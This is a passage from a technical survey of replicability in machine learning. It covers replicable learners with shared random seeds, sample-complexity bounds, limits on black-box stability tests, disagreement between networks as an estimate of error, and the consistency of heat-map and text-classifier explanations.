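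Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* that the shared choices are, in practice, an ordinary random seed. The analyst has to choose the seed without looking at the data, because the guarantee no longer holds if they try several seeds and keep one that makes the halves match.

Sharing a seed doesn't make every learner replicable. According to *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (Kalavasis, Moran and colleagues, 2023), two learners can have the same probability of producing each rule from any given sample, yet only one of them may be replicable. They differ in how they use their random choices.

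### Random rounding

The basic technique makes a single number repeatable. Suppose two samples give estimates of 0.497 and 0.505 for the share of batches with low yield. On a fixed grid with boundaries at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the estimates fall in different cells, so rounding each to the middle of its cell gives 0.45 and 0.55 and increases the difference from 0.008 to 0.1.

Impagliazzo and colleagues instead shift the whole grid by the same random offset in both runs. The estimates are 0.008 apart and the boundaries are 0.1 apart, so a boundary falls between the estimates with probability 0.008/0.1 = 8%. Otherwise, both runs return exactly the same number.

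| Width of the cells | Chance of different answers | Largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 0.1 |

Doubling the width halves the chance of a mismatch but doubles the largest rounding error. Reducing both requires the two estimates to be closer together, which takes more data.

Suppose the answer must be within 0.05 of the truth 99% of the time, and two runs must match 95% of the time. The proof for random rounding requires about 1.25 million cases, compared with about 1,060 from a standard bound for accuracy alone. The proof's figure is conservative because it is based on the largest gap that two good estimates could have. A direct calculation using typical gaps gives about 16,000 cases with a cell width of 0.09, compared with about 660 for accuracy alone.

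Some extra data is unavoidable. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that a replicable learner needs on the order of 1/(τ²ρ²) cases to tell a share of at least ½ + τ from a share of at most ½ − τ, so halving ρ takes four times as much data. An ordinary learner needs about log(1/δ)/τ² cases, where δ is the probability of a wrong answer.

This formula follows from the random cut-off. With n cases, the sampling error is roughly 1/√n. The cut-off can be anywhere in a range of width 2τ, so the chance that it falls within the sampling error is roughly 1/(τ√n). Setting this equal to ρ gives n ≈ 1/(τ²ρ²).

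### Choosing a list or a rule

Impagliazzo and colleagues also use a random cut-off to list the most common values in a distribution. They draw the minimum frequency at random from a narrow range, again with a shared seed.

SIRUS could set its cut-off p₀ in the same way. If p₀ is always 5%, a rule with a long-run frequency of exactly 5% will appear in only one of two lists about half of the time, however large the samples are. Suppose instead that both runs use the same p₀, drawn at random from between 4% and 6%, and that a rule's frequency varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The chance of a mismatch for this rule then falls to about 6%. But every rule in the range has a similar chance of a mismatch, so ten of them would produce more than half a mismatch per pair of lists on average. Gene lists would have many more mismatches, because they can have hundreds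 of genes close to the cut-off.

To choose one rule from a finite set, the learner can use the seed to give every rule a random handicap. Zhang (2026), in *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning*, does this for error-free labels, which means that one of the available rules is right about every case. The learner works as follows:

1. Count the errors C that each rule makes on the sample.
2. Give each rule the weight (1 − C/B)ᵏ, or zero if C is B or more. B is half the number of errors that a rule with the highest acceptable error rate would make on average. The exponent k is about twice the natural logarithm of the number of rules, and at least 4.
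3. Use the shared seed to draw a random number for each rule from an exponential distribution.
4. Divide each rule's random number by its weight, and return the rule with the smallest result.

Each rule's chance of winning is proportional to its weight. Suppose there are two rules, one always right and the other wrong about one case in 2,000. Each sample has 2,000 cases and the highest acceptable error rate is 10%, so B is 100 and k is 4. The first sample contains no case that the flawed rule gets wrong, and the second contains one.

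A learner that returns the first rule on its list with no errors could switch from the flawed rule to the correct one. In Zhang's method, the flawed rule's weight only drops from 1 to 0.96, and its chance of being chosen from 50% to 49%. Because both runs use the same random numbers, they return different rules only about 1% of the time. With separate random numbers, they would differ half the time. The drawback is that Zhang's method often returns the flawed rule even when the flaw shows up in the data, but that rule is still far more accurate than required.

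### The price in data

The bounds for choosing a rule depend on four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The number of rules in the class, meaning the set the learner chooses from |
| ε | The highest acceptable error rate on new cases |
| δ | The highest acceptable probability that the returned rule's error rate is above ε |
| ρ | The highest acceptable probability that two runs return different rules |

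If the labels are noisy, even the best rule in the class makes mistakes, so ε becomes the largest acceptable gap between the returned rule's error rate and the best rule's.

Early general methods borrowed from *differential privacy*, which requires that changing one person's record hardly affects the probability of any output. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stability is Stable* how to convert private learners into replicable ones when there are finitely many possible outputs. The conversion roughly squares the amount of data needed and can take far too long to compute. They also proved that some problems are easy to solve privately but impossible to solve replicably without breaking public-key cryptography. For noisy labels, they showed that the amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of log M.

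How many cases are needed when the labels are error-free was an open question until 2026. Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, proved that some classes need about (log M)^(3/2)/ε cases. In their example, the inputs are points spread evenly over many circles, and each rule labels about half of every circle "yes". They found a learner that nearly matches the bound for this example, with an extra factor of 1/ρ, but couldn't extend it to other classes. They tentatively conjectured that a factor of 1/ρ would be enough in general.

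Zhang disproved that conjecture in September 2026 by proving a higher minimum for the worst case, and in October added a learner that achieves this minimum up to a constant factor. These are the results for error-free labels, leaving out constant factors:

| Requirement | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | (log M + log(1/δ)) / ε |
| Identical rules, when the learner knows how the inputs are distributed | (log M)^(3/2) / (ερ) + log(1/δ) / ε |
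| Identical rules, when it doesn't | (log M)² / (ερ²) + log(1/δ) / ε |

Each formula gives enough cases for any finite class with M rules. The last formula is also the best possible in the worst case, because for every M some class with at most M rules needs that many cases. The proof covers ε up to 1/16 and δ and ρ up to 0.0001. The exponent of 3/2 in the middle row is consistent with the example from Larsen and colleagues, where the inputs have a uniform distribution that the learner can know in advance.

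For 1,000 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = ρ = 0.05, guaranteeing accuracy alone takes about 100 cases, while Zhang's guarantee of identical rules takes 25 million. The constants in the proof may be larger than necessary, but they don't explain the whole gap, since 1/ρ² is already 400.

Answering several questions requires still more data. If ten independent answers each have a 5% chance of changing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Lowering each answer's chance to about 0.5% brings the overall chance down to about 5%, but takes about 100 times as much data as one question. In *Replicable Composition*, Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues (2026) reduce this factor for k questions from k² to roughly k by coordinating the random choices across them, which only works when all the questions are known in advance. They prove that the factor of k² is unavoidable in the worst case if each question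 can depend on the earlier answers. Decision trees have a similar structure, since each split determines which cases the next question is about.

The formulas above also need a finite class. Rules of the form "temperature above c", where c can be any real number, have no replicable learner that works for every distribution, because their *Littlestone dimension* is infinite. This dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner by presenting cases one at a time. Here the opponent can always choose a new temperature between two earlier ones. Allowing only 1,000 values of c makes the class finite, but they will be too coarse if nearly all the temperatures fall between two adjacent ones.

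### Requiring agreement on most inputs

*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) relaxes the requirement so that small differences in a threshold no longer matter. A learner is *(ρ, γ)-approximately replicable* if, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the rules from two runs disagree on no more than a share γ of the inputs that occur in practice. For example, with ρ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, at least 95% of pairs of runs must give rules that make the same prediction on at least 99% of those inputs.

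When labels are error-free, an accurate learner gives similar answers on different samples, because two rules that are nearly always right can only rarely disagree. With noisy labels, two equally good rules can disagree much more often, so the learner needs another mechanism to keep its answers similar.

The next table compares the requirements for learning with noisy labels when ρ and γ are fixed. The *VC dimension* of the class, d, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. The last column ignores constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

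| Requirement | Labelled cases needed | With d = 100 and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Agreement on most inputs | d/ε² + 1/ε⁴ | 20,000 |
| Identical rules, with some unlabelled cases shared between the runs | d²/ε² | 1,000,000 |

The relaxation also makes rules of the form "temperature above c" learnable, where c can be any real number. Hopkins and colleagues give a learner for this class that needs roughly 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²ε²) cases.

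Their general method for noisy labels runs an ordinary learner about 1/ρ² times and combines the results, so the final rule may be too long to read, as with bagged trees. The method also still needs a shared seed. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, for any class with a VC dimension of at least 2, a deterministic learner can't be accurate and also reliably produce rules that agree on even half of the inputs. Because the guarantee covers only predictions, the two rules could still rely on different features, like two gene lists that classify most patients the same way.

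### Testing whether an arbitrary learner is stable

Most learners in use have no such guarantee. There are strict limits on what an analyst can show about a learner's stability by running it on many splits of the available data.

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, study how to test whether a learner's predictions change much when one training case is removed. They call a learner stable at sample size n if removing one of the n cases has at most probability q of changing the prediction for a new case by more than a chosen amount. The learner uses the same random seed with and without the removed case. The test can run the learner on any data, including resampled or invented cases, but can't read its code. For every unstable learner and every data distribution, the probability that the test wrongly certifies the learner as stable must be at most α.

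This is hard because a learner's instability can depend on a value that the analyst's data don't contain. Suppose a learner always returns the same rule unless its training data include a batch with a pressure of exactly 8.3174, in which case its predictions change wildly whenever a batch is removed. If one batch in 950 has this pressure, about 10% of training sets of 100 batches will contain one. An analyst with 100 batches therefore has about a 90% chance of having none, and the learner will then look perfectly stable on every split and resample. Made-up data will reveal the instability only if they happen to include that exact pressure.

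This learner looks perfectly stable 90% of the time. To wrongly certify it no more than 10% of the time, a test can certify a learner that looks perfectly stable only about 11% of the time, since 0.9 × 11% ≈ 10%. A learner that really is perfectly stable looks the same, so the test will fail to certify it about 89% of the time.

Kim and Barber prove the general version. If q* is the true probability of a large change, then

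probability of certifying a stable learner ≤ α × ((1 − q*) / (1 − q))^κ

where κ is the amount of available data divided by the sample size n, as long as unlabelled cases are plentiful. With α and q both at 10%, the limits are:

| Available data, as a multiple of n | Learner that never changes (q* = 0) | Learner that changes 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 12% | 11% |
| 10 | 29% | 17% |
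| 20 | 82% | 29% |

A simple test does as well as all of these limits allow. It divides the data into separate sets of n cases, trains the learner on each set with and without its last case, and counts how often leaving out that case makes a large change. Splitting the same data in more ways can't improve on it. Knowing that the learner always returns something simple, such as a linear function, doesn't help either, because the difficulty comes from the learner's hidden workings rather than the rules it returns.

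The proof needs a value that the test never tries, so it assumes that the inputs or outcomes have infinitely many possible values. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends it to finite sets of values and limited computing, measured by the total number of training cases the test feeds to the learner over all its runs. Thirty yes-or-no attributes give about a billion possible inputs, so a million training cases cover at most 0.1% of them and barely change the limit on the test. When data are scarce, a finite set of values helps only if the test can try a large share of them.

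A yes-or-no outcome makes one part of the problem easier, because the test can try both values. A large supply of unlabelled inputs might then make up for a shortage of labelled cases. Luo and Barber's theorem doesn't rule this out, but it doesn't provide a test that achieves it. The available computation also limits the test, which has little power if it can run the learner only a few times, however much data there is.

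The same trick also defeats a split-sample check, even though these theorems are about removing one case and the check compares two entirely separate samples. Suppose 10% of half-samples contain a batch at the special pressure, and the learner then returns a different rule. Two fresh half-samples will give different rules 18% of the time. But 81% of datasets contain no such batch in either half, and every possible split of those datasets will show perfect agreement.

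It is much easier to show that a learner is unstable than that it is stable. If a learner gave different rules for at most 5% of pairs of samples, two random halves would rarely produce a mismatch, so even one mismatch is evidence that the true rate is higher.

Impagliazzo and colleagues list efficient testing among the advantages of replicability, but they assume a supply of fresh samples, so this doesn't contradict the impossibility results. If 59 independent pairs of samples, each with a new shared seed, all give matching rules, the analyst can be 95% confident that the mismatch rate for that distribution is below 5%. This test takes 118 times as much data as fitting one rule.

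Few real learning algorithms have a hidden trigger like the special pressure, so agreement between halves is still useful evidence about a familiar method such as C4.5, though the analyst is relying partly on knowledge of how the method works. For some methods, including ridge regression and nearest-neighbour prediction, mathematicians have proved stability, so analysts don't need to test for it.

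An analyst with 10,000 records could also test a learner at a sample size of 400, where κ is 25 and the limit is no longer a serious obstacle. The result would apply to rules fitted on 400 records, not to the one fitted on all 10,000. For the full dataset, Kim and Barber suggest the weaker question of whether one more random case would change the predictions, given the records already collected. They leave open whether a test could answer it more reliably.

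## Neural networks trained on separate halves of the data

A neural network contains thousands or millions of numerical weights, and two networks can have very different weights but give the same answers. A split-sample check therefore compares the two networks' predictions or their *heat maps*, which mark the parts of an input that mattered most for a prediction.

Comparing two networks' predictions doesn't require the true outcomes, so researchers have asked whether they can estimate the networks' error rate from how often the two disagree on unlabelled inputs.

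### Networks that disagree about as often as they are wrong

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, reported that the share of new inputs on which two classifiers agree is often close to each classifier's accuracy, even when that accuracy is low. They trained each pair with the same method on random, non-overlapping, equal-sized parts of a dataset, and every classifier fitted its own training data perfectly. The tests included neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), kernel methods on images, and decision trees on 92 smaller tasks.

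In the experiments, pairs of networks that each classified about 50% of photographs correctly, choosing among ten classes, surprisingly also agreed with each other on about 50%. If their mistakes had been unrelated and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would have agreed on only 28%. If they had tended to make the same mistakes, they could have agreed on far more than 50%.

The rate at which two networks disagree matches their error rate over the whole dataset, but not on individual inputs. If 90% of networks make the same mistake on a photograph and the other 10% are right, the error rate for that photograph is 90%, but two random networks disagree on it only 18% of the time. On other photographs, disagreement is more common than error, and the differences cancel out. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore rejected the simple explanation that every network gets the easy inputs right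 and guesses at random on the rest. If that were true, both rates would be zero on each easy input and equal on each hard one, because a random guess matches another network's guess as often as it matches the truth.

Another of their experiments gives a partial explanation. They trained a network to distinguish animals from objects, after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The network then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects, but made few extra mistakes on other animals. If networks generally reproduce the mix of labels they learned from, a second network's prediction resembles a fresh label, so comparing the first network with the second gives about the same result as comparing it with the truth. Nakkiran and Bansal could prove this only for a much simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar training case, and only under certain conditions.

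### Training twice on the same data

Training a network usually involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the cases. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, tested whether these choices alone would produce the same pattern. They trained some pairs of networks on separate halves of the data and others on the same data with different random choices. These are their averages for a network called ResNet18, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

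| What differed between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and random choices | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

They also varied settings such as the width and depth of the networks, and used CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. The error rate was usually 90% to 100% of the disagreement rate when the networks trained on different images, and 100% to 130% when they trained on the same images. The match was about as close when the networks trained on only 2,000 images and the error rate rose above 50%.

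If networks trained on separate halves disagree on 35% of the images, that doesn't by itself show that the halves were too small to settle the answers, because networks trained on identical images disagree on 30%. The effects of changing the images and changing the random choices can't simply be added, since changing either one produces nearly as much disagreement as changing both.

The analyst also needs a second training run on each half. If networks trained on the same half disagree almost as much as networks trained on different halves, holding the data constant would do little to make the predictions repeatable.

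### What disagreement proves without any assumptions

If two rules give different answers for the same input, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement rate, d, therefore can't exceed the sum of the two error rates:

d ≤ e₁ + e₂

If two rules disagree on 20% of inputs, their error rates add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more. This holds for any number of possible answers, as long as the disagreement rate and both error rates refer to the same inputs.

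The inequality gives no upper limit on the error, because two rules can agree on everything and both be wrong. For two networks with the same error rate e, disagreement can be anywhere from 0 to 2e. Nakkiran and Bansal found disagreement close to e, the middle of this range, which the inequality does not explain.

In 2004, Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, derived a slightly stronger limit for yes-or-no questions. It concerns the learner's average error over many training samples. For a given input x, let eₓ be the probability that a newly trained rule is wrong. Two independently trained rules disagree when one is right and the other is wrong, which has probability

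dₓ = 2eₓ(1 − eₓ)

Averaging over inputs gives d = 2(e − average of eₓ²), where e is the average error. The average of the squares is at least the square of the average, so d ≤ 2e(1 − e). Solving for e gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ e ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

With 20% disagreement, the average error must be between 11.3% and 88.7%. The upper limit is rarely useful, since it is never below 50%.

Disagreement also measures how much a learner's errors vary between training samples. For a single input, the variance of the error is half the disagreement rate, so an analyst can estimate it without knowing the correct answer. Madani and colleagues also proved that the variance of a rule's overall error rate is at most half the overall disagreement rate. With 20% disagreement, the standard deviation is at most 32 percentage points, but they note that it is often much smaller.

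They tested disagreement as an estimate of error on eight yes-or-no tasks, such as telling articles about baseball from articles about hockey. They split each training set in half, trained a linear classifier on each half, and measured disagreement on unlabelled cases. They repeated this for 30 splits of each of 30 training sets. To avoid being misled by a constant learner, they used the higher of two values: the lower limit from the formula and the error on the training data. This safeguard can still fail, for example with a learner that memorises its training cases and gives the same answer for everything else.

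With random training sets, the estimate was too low on all eight tasks, and ordinary cross-validation was better. But when a program chose training cases that were hard to classify, a common way to reduce labelling, cross-validation greatly overestimated the error because it tested the classifiers on these unusually hard cases. Disagreement on ordinary unlabelled cases then gave a much better estimate.

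### When disagreement equals error

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the networks are *calibrated* as a group. The networks are calibrated if, among the inputs for which a share q of them predict "yes", the correct answer is "yes" for a share q of those inputs.

Take the inputs for which 80% of networks predict "yes" and 20% predict "no". Two random networks disagree on such an input with probability

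0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

If the group is calibrated, "yes" is true for 80% of these inputs, and 20% of networks are wrong about each of them. "No" is true for the other 20%, and 80% of networks are wrong about those. The average error is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

The same argument works for every value of q, so it also works for all the inputs together. But the disagreement rate depends only on the predictions and stays at 32% even if the group isn't calibrated:

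| Share of these inputs for which "yes" is true | Disagreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32% | 20% |
| 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 60% | 32% | 44% |
| 0% | 32% | 80% |

The top and bottom rows are the limits that Madani and colleagues' formula gives for 32% disagreement. This disagreement rate limits the average error to between 20% and 80%, and calibration determines a single value in that range.

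Short rules often aren't calibrated in this sense. Suppose "yes" is true for 80% of a group of cases that the learner can't tell apart. A network that fits every label in its training data will predict "yes" for about 80% of new cases in the group, so its error rate and its rate of disagreement with a second such network are both about 32%. A short rule gives the whole group one answer. With enough data that answer will be "yes", so two such rules never disagree, although each is wrong 20% of the time. The short rule is more accurate than the network, but disagreement doesn't reveal its errors. A majority vote of many networks has the same problem.

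Classifiers can disagree with each other far less often than they are wrong. Kim's breast cancer classifiers, which shared some training patients, disagreed on as few as 3.5% of test patients but misclassified roughly 35%.

Jiang and colleagues also proved that the difference between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of how far the group is from calibration. They calculate this measure by finding the gap between each value of q and how often an answer with that share of the votes is correct, weighting each gap by how common such cases are, and adding up the results over all possible answers. In the third row of the table, "yes" has 80% of the votes but is right 60% of the time, and "no" has 20% but is right 40% of the time, so the measure is 20 + 20 = 40 points, while the actual difference is 12. In the ResNet18 experiment, the measure was also three to four times the actual difference.

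The theorem is about averages over many training runs, but in practice a single pair of networks gave a good estimate, and Jiang and colleagues do not explain why.

### The problem of checking calibration

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that using this theorem to estimate error is circular. An analyst needs labels to check whether the networks are calibrated on new inputs, and could use those labels to measure the error directly.

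They also simplify the theorem by showing that the expected disagreement is the error rate that the group of networks predicts for itself. If the votes split 80% to 20%, an answer drawn from the votes matches a truth drawn from the same votes with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, so the predicted error is 32%. The theorem then reduces to the statement that the predicted error is correct if the predicted probabilities are correct. This is true of any model that outputs probabilities, including a single network.

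To test whether calibration can be taken for granted, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10. They measured calibration first on inputs with little disagreement, and it got worse as they gradually added inputs with more. It was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same ten classes from another source. However, the difference between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. The pattern in the original experiments therefore seems to be real, but the calibration theorem doesn't fully explain it.

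After reading a draft of this critique, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat about the circularity to the final version of their paper. They suggest that calibration may be a safe assumption when the new inputs resemble the training data. They had also tested networks on four styles of picture: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For networks first trained on a large image collection, error and disagreement roughly matched for most combinations of training and test styles. The exceptions, which an analyst couldn't have identified without labels, were going from photographs to cartoons or sketches, and from sketches to photographs.

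Labeling a few cases is often better than relying on this assumption. If the true error rate is 34%, checking 200 random cases gives an estimate with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points. That is about the same as the difference between error and disagreement for ResNet18 networks trained on the same images. The estimate from labels also remains valid when the inputs change.

### Disagreement between language models

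Developers usually adapt a language model to a task by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. Two copies of a model fine-tuned on separate halves of those examples still share everything the model learned before, so they may make the same mistakes even though no example appears in both halves.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested how much this matters for models of language and images. It studied a related pattern, in which the agreement between models changes in the same way as their accuracy when they are given a new kind of data. Researchers can then use agreement to predict accuracy on the new data without labels.

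The researchers fine-tuned copies of one model, varying the order of the examples, the subset each copy received, or the initial weights of the small final layer that produces the answer. Only varying the initial weights reliably produced the pattern, so giving each copy different examples, as a split-sample check does, was not enough. Low disagreement between two models fine-tuned on separate halves of the data is therefore weak evidence that either model is accurate.

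Using two different models avoids some of this shared history. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) use a second model to measure how unlikely the first model's answer is. They designed this method to catch confident mistakes, which a model's own confidence score can't reveal. The two models may still have learned from much of the same text, so some mistakes will be likely under both.

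Disagreement can also mean that a question has no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with people who had sorted the same texts into categories. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models matched a given person's label about 89% of the time when two other people agreed on the text, but only 66% when those two disagreed. More training data would not remove this kind of disagreement, and counting all of it as error is misleading.

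### Heat maps from networks trained on different images

Two networks can make the same prediction for different reasons. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) compared heat maps from networks trained on different parts of a dataset to see whether the explanations were repeatable.

They divided the images into five parts and trained five networks, each with a different part left out. For each image, they compared the heat map from the network that had not trained on it with the heat maps from the other four. They reasoned that two networks trained on the same image might produce the same heat map because both had overfitted to it. Including a network that had not trained on the image tests whether the explanation depends on that training. When the data are split into two halves, one of the two networks has always been trained without the image, because each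 image is in only one half.

However, any two of the five networks shared three quarters of their training images. As with the CALM models, networks trained on separate halves would probably agree less.

The researchers compared two heat maps by ranking the pixels in each from most to least important and calculating the correlation between the rankings. They defined the distance between the maps as one minus the absolute value of this correlation. Taking the absolute value makes two exactly opposite rankings count as identical, which seems wrong for an explanation.

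They sorted the comparisons into two groups. Group S⁼ contains those where both networks classified the image correctly, and S^≠ contains those where only one did. They ignored images that both networks got wrong. They then calculated two scores:

- *MeGe* (mean generalizability) is 1 / (1 + the average distance in S⁼). It is high if networks that are both right give similar heat maps.
- *ReCo* (relative consistency) is high if distances are small in S⁼ and large in S^≠. For a given cut-off, it adds the share of distances up to the cut-off that come from S⁼ to the share of those above it that come from S^≠, and subtracts 1. The score is the highest value for any cut-off.

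Suppose there are 80 comparisons in S⁼ and 20 in S^≠. One cut-off has 75 distances below it, 70 of them from S⁼, and 25 above it, 15 of them from S^≠. This gives 70/75 + 15/25 − 1 = 0.53. But if a higher cut-off left only the largest distance above it, and that distance came from S^≠, the result would rise to 80/99 + 1 − 1 = 0.81 because of a single comparison. A few extreme cases can therefore distort the result of the formula as published.

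The researchers tested seven heat-map methods on four image collections. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE did best overall. The first two use the activity in a late layer of the network, while RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. All three produce fairly coarse maps, which may partly explain why their maps agree between networks, just as dividing the brain into larger regions made the weights more reliable.

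On ImageNet photographs, RISE had a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59, compared with 0.40 and 0.20 for a basic method that measures how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. With the stated distance, MeGe can't fall below 0.5, so the published scores must involve some further scaling. The order of the methods is probably more informative than their exact scores.

Some methods multiply the importance of each pixel by its brightness. Fel and colleagues point out that this makes heat maps from different networks look more alike, because each map is multiplied by the same image. Part of the agreement then comes from the image and would be there whatever the networks had learned.

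To check the scores, the researchers added noise to some networks' weights and trained other networks on partly incorrect labels. Both scores fell, but a standard measure of *fidelity*, which tests whether a heat map reflects what the network uses, hardly changed. This makes sense because a heat map can accurately show what a network uses even if the network has learned something useless.

The type of network mattered as much as the type of heat map. Fel and colleagues also tried *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output can't change by more than the input does. On CIFAR-10, these had about the same accuracy as ordinary networks, but most of their ReCo scores were much higher:

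| Heat map method | Ordinary network | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Saliency (sensitivity to each pixel) | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.09 | 0.50 |

SmoothGrad, which averages the network's sensitivity to each pixel over noisy copies of the image, went from one of the worst methods to the best. A heat map method may therefore score poorly because of the network it is explaining.

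ReCo also assumes that two networks with different predictions should have different heat maps, but both could use the same part of an image in different ways. In his later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) writes that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there. He reports that heat maps helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

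### Different explanations from the same images

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, kept the training data the same and varied only the random seed, the image order and the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random). They used handwritten digits and 77,483 chest X-rays, about half of them from patients with fluid in the lungs.

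They measured consistency by training a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a given heat map. If M is the classifier's accuracy, then

consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

averaged over pairs of networks. A classifier that can only guess gives a consistency of 1, and one that is always right gives 0. These are some of the results for SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction:

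| Model | Images | Consistency | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 0.94 | 94% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | Digits | 0.22 | 99% |
| Network with two convolutional layers | Digits | 0.07 | 99% |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 0 | 99% |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 0.33 | 76% |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121 networks | X-rays | 0.34 | 81% |

For the X-ray networks, a consistency of 0.33 means the classifier identified the source of a heat map about 83% of the time. The heat maps differed both in medically important areas, such as the lungs and heart, and in the background.

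This measure is hard to compare with the correlation that Fel and colleagues used. If one network always gave a single corner pixel a slightly higher score than the other network did, the classifier could tell their heat maps apart every time, and the consistency would be 0 even though the maps were nearly identical. If both networks produced random noise, the classifier could only guess, and the consistency would be 1 even though the maps for each image had nothing in common. ResNet18's score of 0 therefore shows that its heat maps differ systematically, but the differences could be small.

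For a given set of images, a support vector machine normally has one best solution, so changing the seed or the order of the images should make little difference. Watson and colleagues conclude that support vector machines are immune to the problem, but stability under those changes doesn't show how the machines would respond to different images. Tian and Zalesky's linear models of brain scans were also almost perfectly repeatable on the same people, but not on separate halves of the sample.

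A consistent heat map can also highlight the wrong feature. Watson and colleagues mention an earlier pneumonia detector that relied on metal tokens radiologists had placed in the X-rays. The tokens indicated which hospital an image came from, and some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Networks trained on either half of the data could wrongly rely on the tokens, just as they could on head movement in brain scans.

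### Explanations of text classifiers

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied a similar problem by fine-tuning 200 copies of a small language model for each task, using the same texts but different random seeds. They kept copies with about the same accuracy and used only texts that all of these copies classified identically. For each copy, they calculated how much every word contributed to the prediction. They measured the correlation between each copy's explanation and the average explanation of the others.

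This measure gives higher values than comparing the copies in pairs, because averaging removes much of the noise. If each explanation varies independently around a common pattern, a correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 between two copies. Someone who trains one model on each half of the data will see the lower figure.

The simplest task was to classify ten-word sentences by whether they contained "John" or "James". Every model was 100% accurate, and their explanations were almost identical, with nearly all the weight on the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable, although the name still determined the answer.

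The stability of the explanations differed significantly between two realistic tasks. In one, the models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts with 99.8% accuracy. In the other, they distinguished news from opinion in French press articles with about 96% accuracy. Loncour and colleagues think the main reason for the difference is that the two kinds of abstract have more distinctive vocabularies than news and opinion articles do, but the texts in the two tasks also differed in length and language.

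In another version of the simple task, the researchers replaced "James" with a random word, so that a sentence belonged to the second class only if it didn't contain "John". The models were still perfectly accurate, but for the second class the correlation with the average explanation dropped to about 0.7. The explanation method can only assign importance to words that are in the text, so it can't show that "John" is missing. It gave weight to other words instead, often those at the beginning or end of the sentence or next to the replaced word. A written rule could have stated the pattern exactly, as "the sentence does not contain John".

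## Categories and hypotheses discovered in text

Researchers who study text often have to work out their categories before they can measure anything. For example, to test whether reading a message changes what people write about politics, they first need to sort the answers into topics, which they usually find by reading the answers or running a program that groups them. In *How to make causal inferences using texts*, Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) call the rule that assigns texts to categories a *codebook* and identify two problems with measuring an effect on the same texts used to create it.

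One problem is that the categories depend on who happened to get the message. In one example, an experiment randomly selects two of four people to receive a treatment such as the message.

| | Topic with the treatment | Topic without it |
|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2 | Candidates' morals | Taxes |
| Persons 3 and 4 | Polarization | Immigration |

The researchers can choose the two people to treat in six ways. If they treat persons 1 and 2, they see answers only about morals and immigration, so they get two categories. If they treat persons 3 and 4, they see answers only about polarization and taxes. The other four choices produce all four categories.

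Egami and colleagues argue that the bias of such an estimate is undefined because there is no fixed quantity to compare it with. The morals category illustrates the problem. The treatment makes two of the four people write about morals, so its true effect on that topic is 50 percentage points. If the researchers had chosen this category in advance, the six possible experiments would give estimates of 100, 50, 50, 50, 50 and 0, which average 50. If they instead take their categories from the answers, the last experiment has no morals category and gives no estimate, and the other five estimates average 60.

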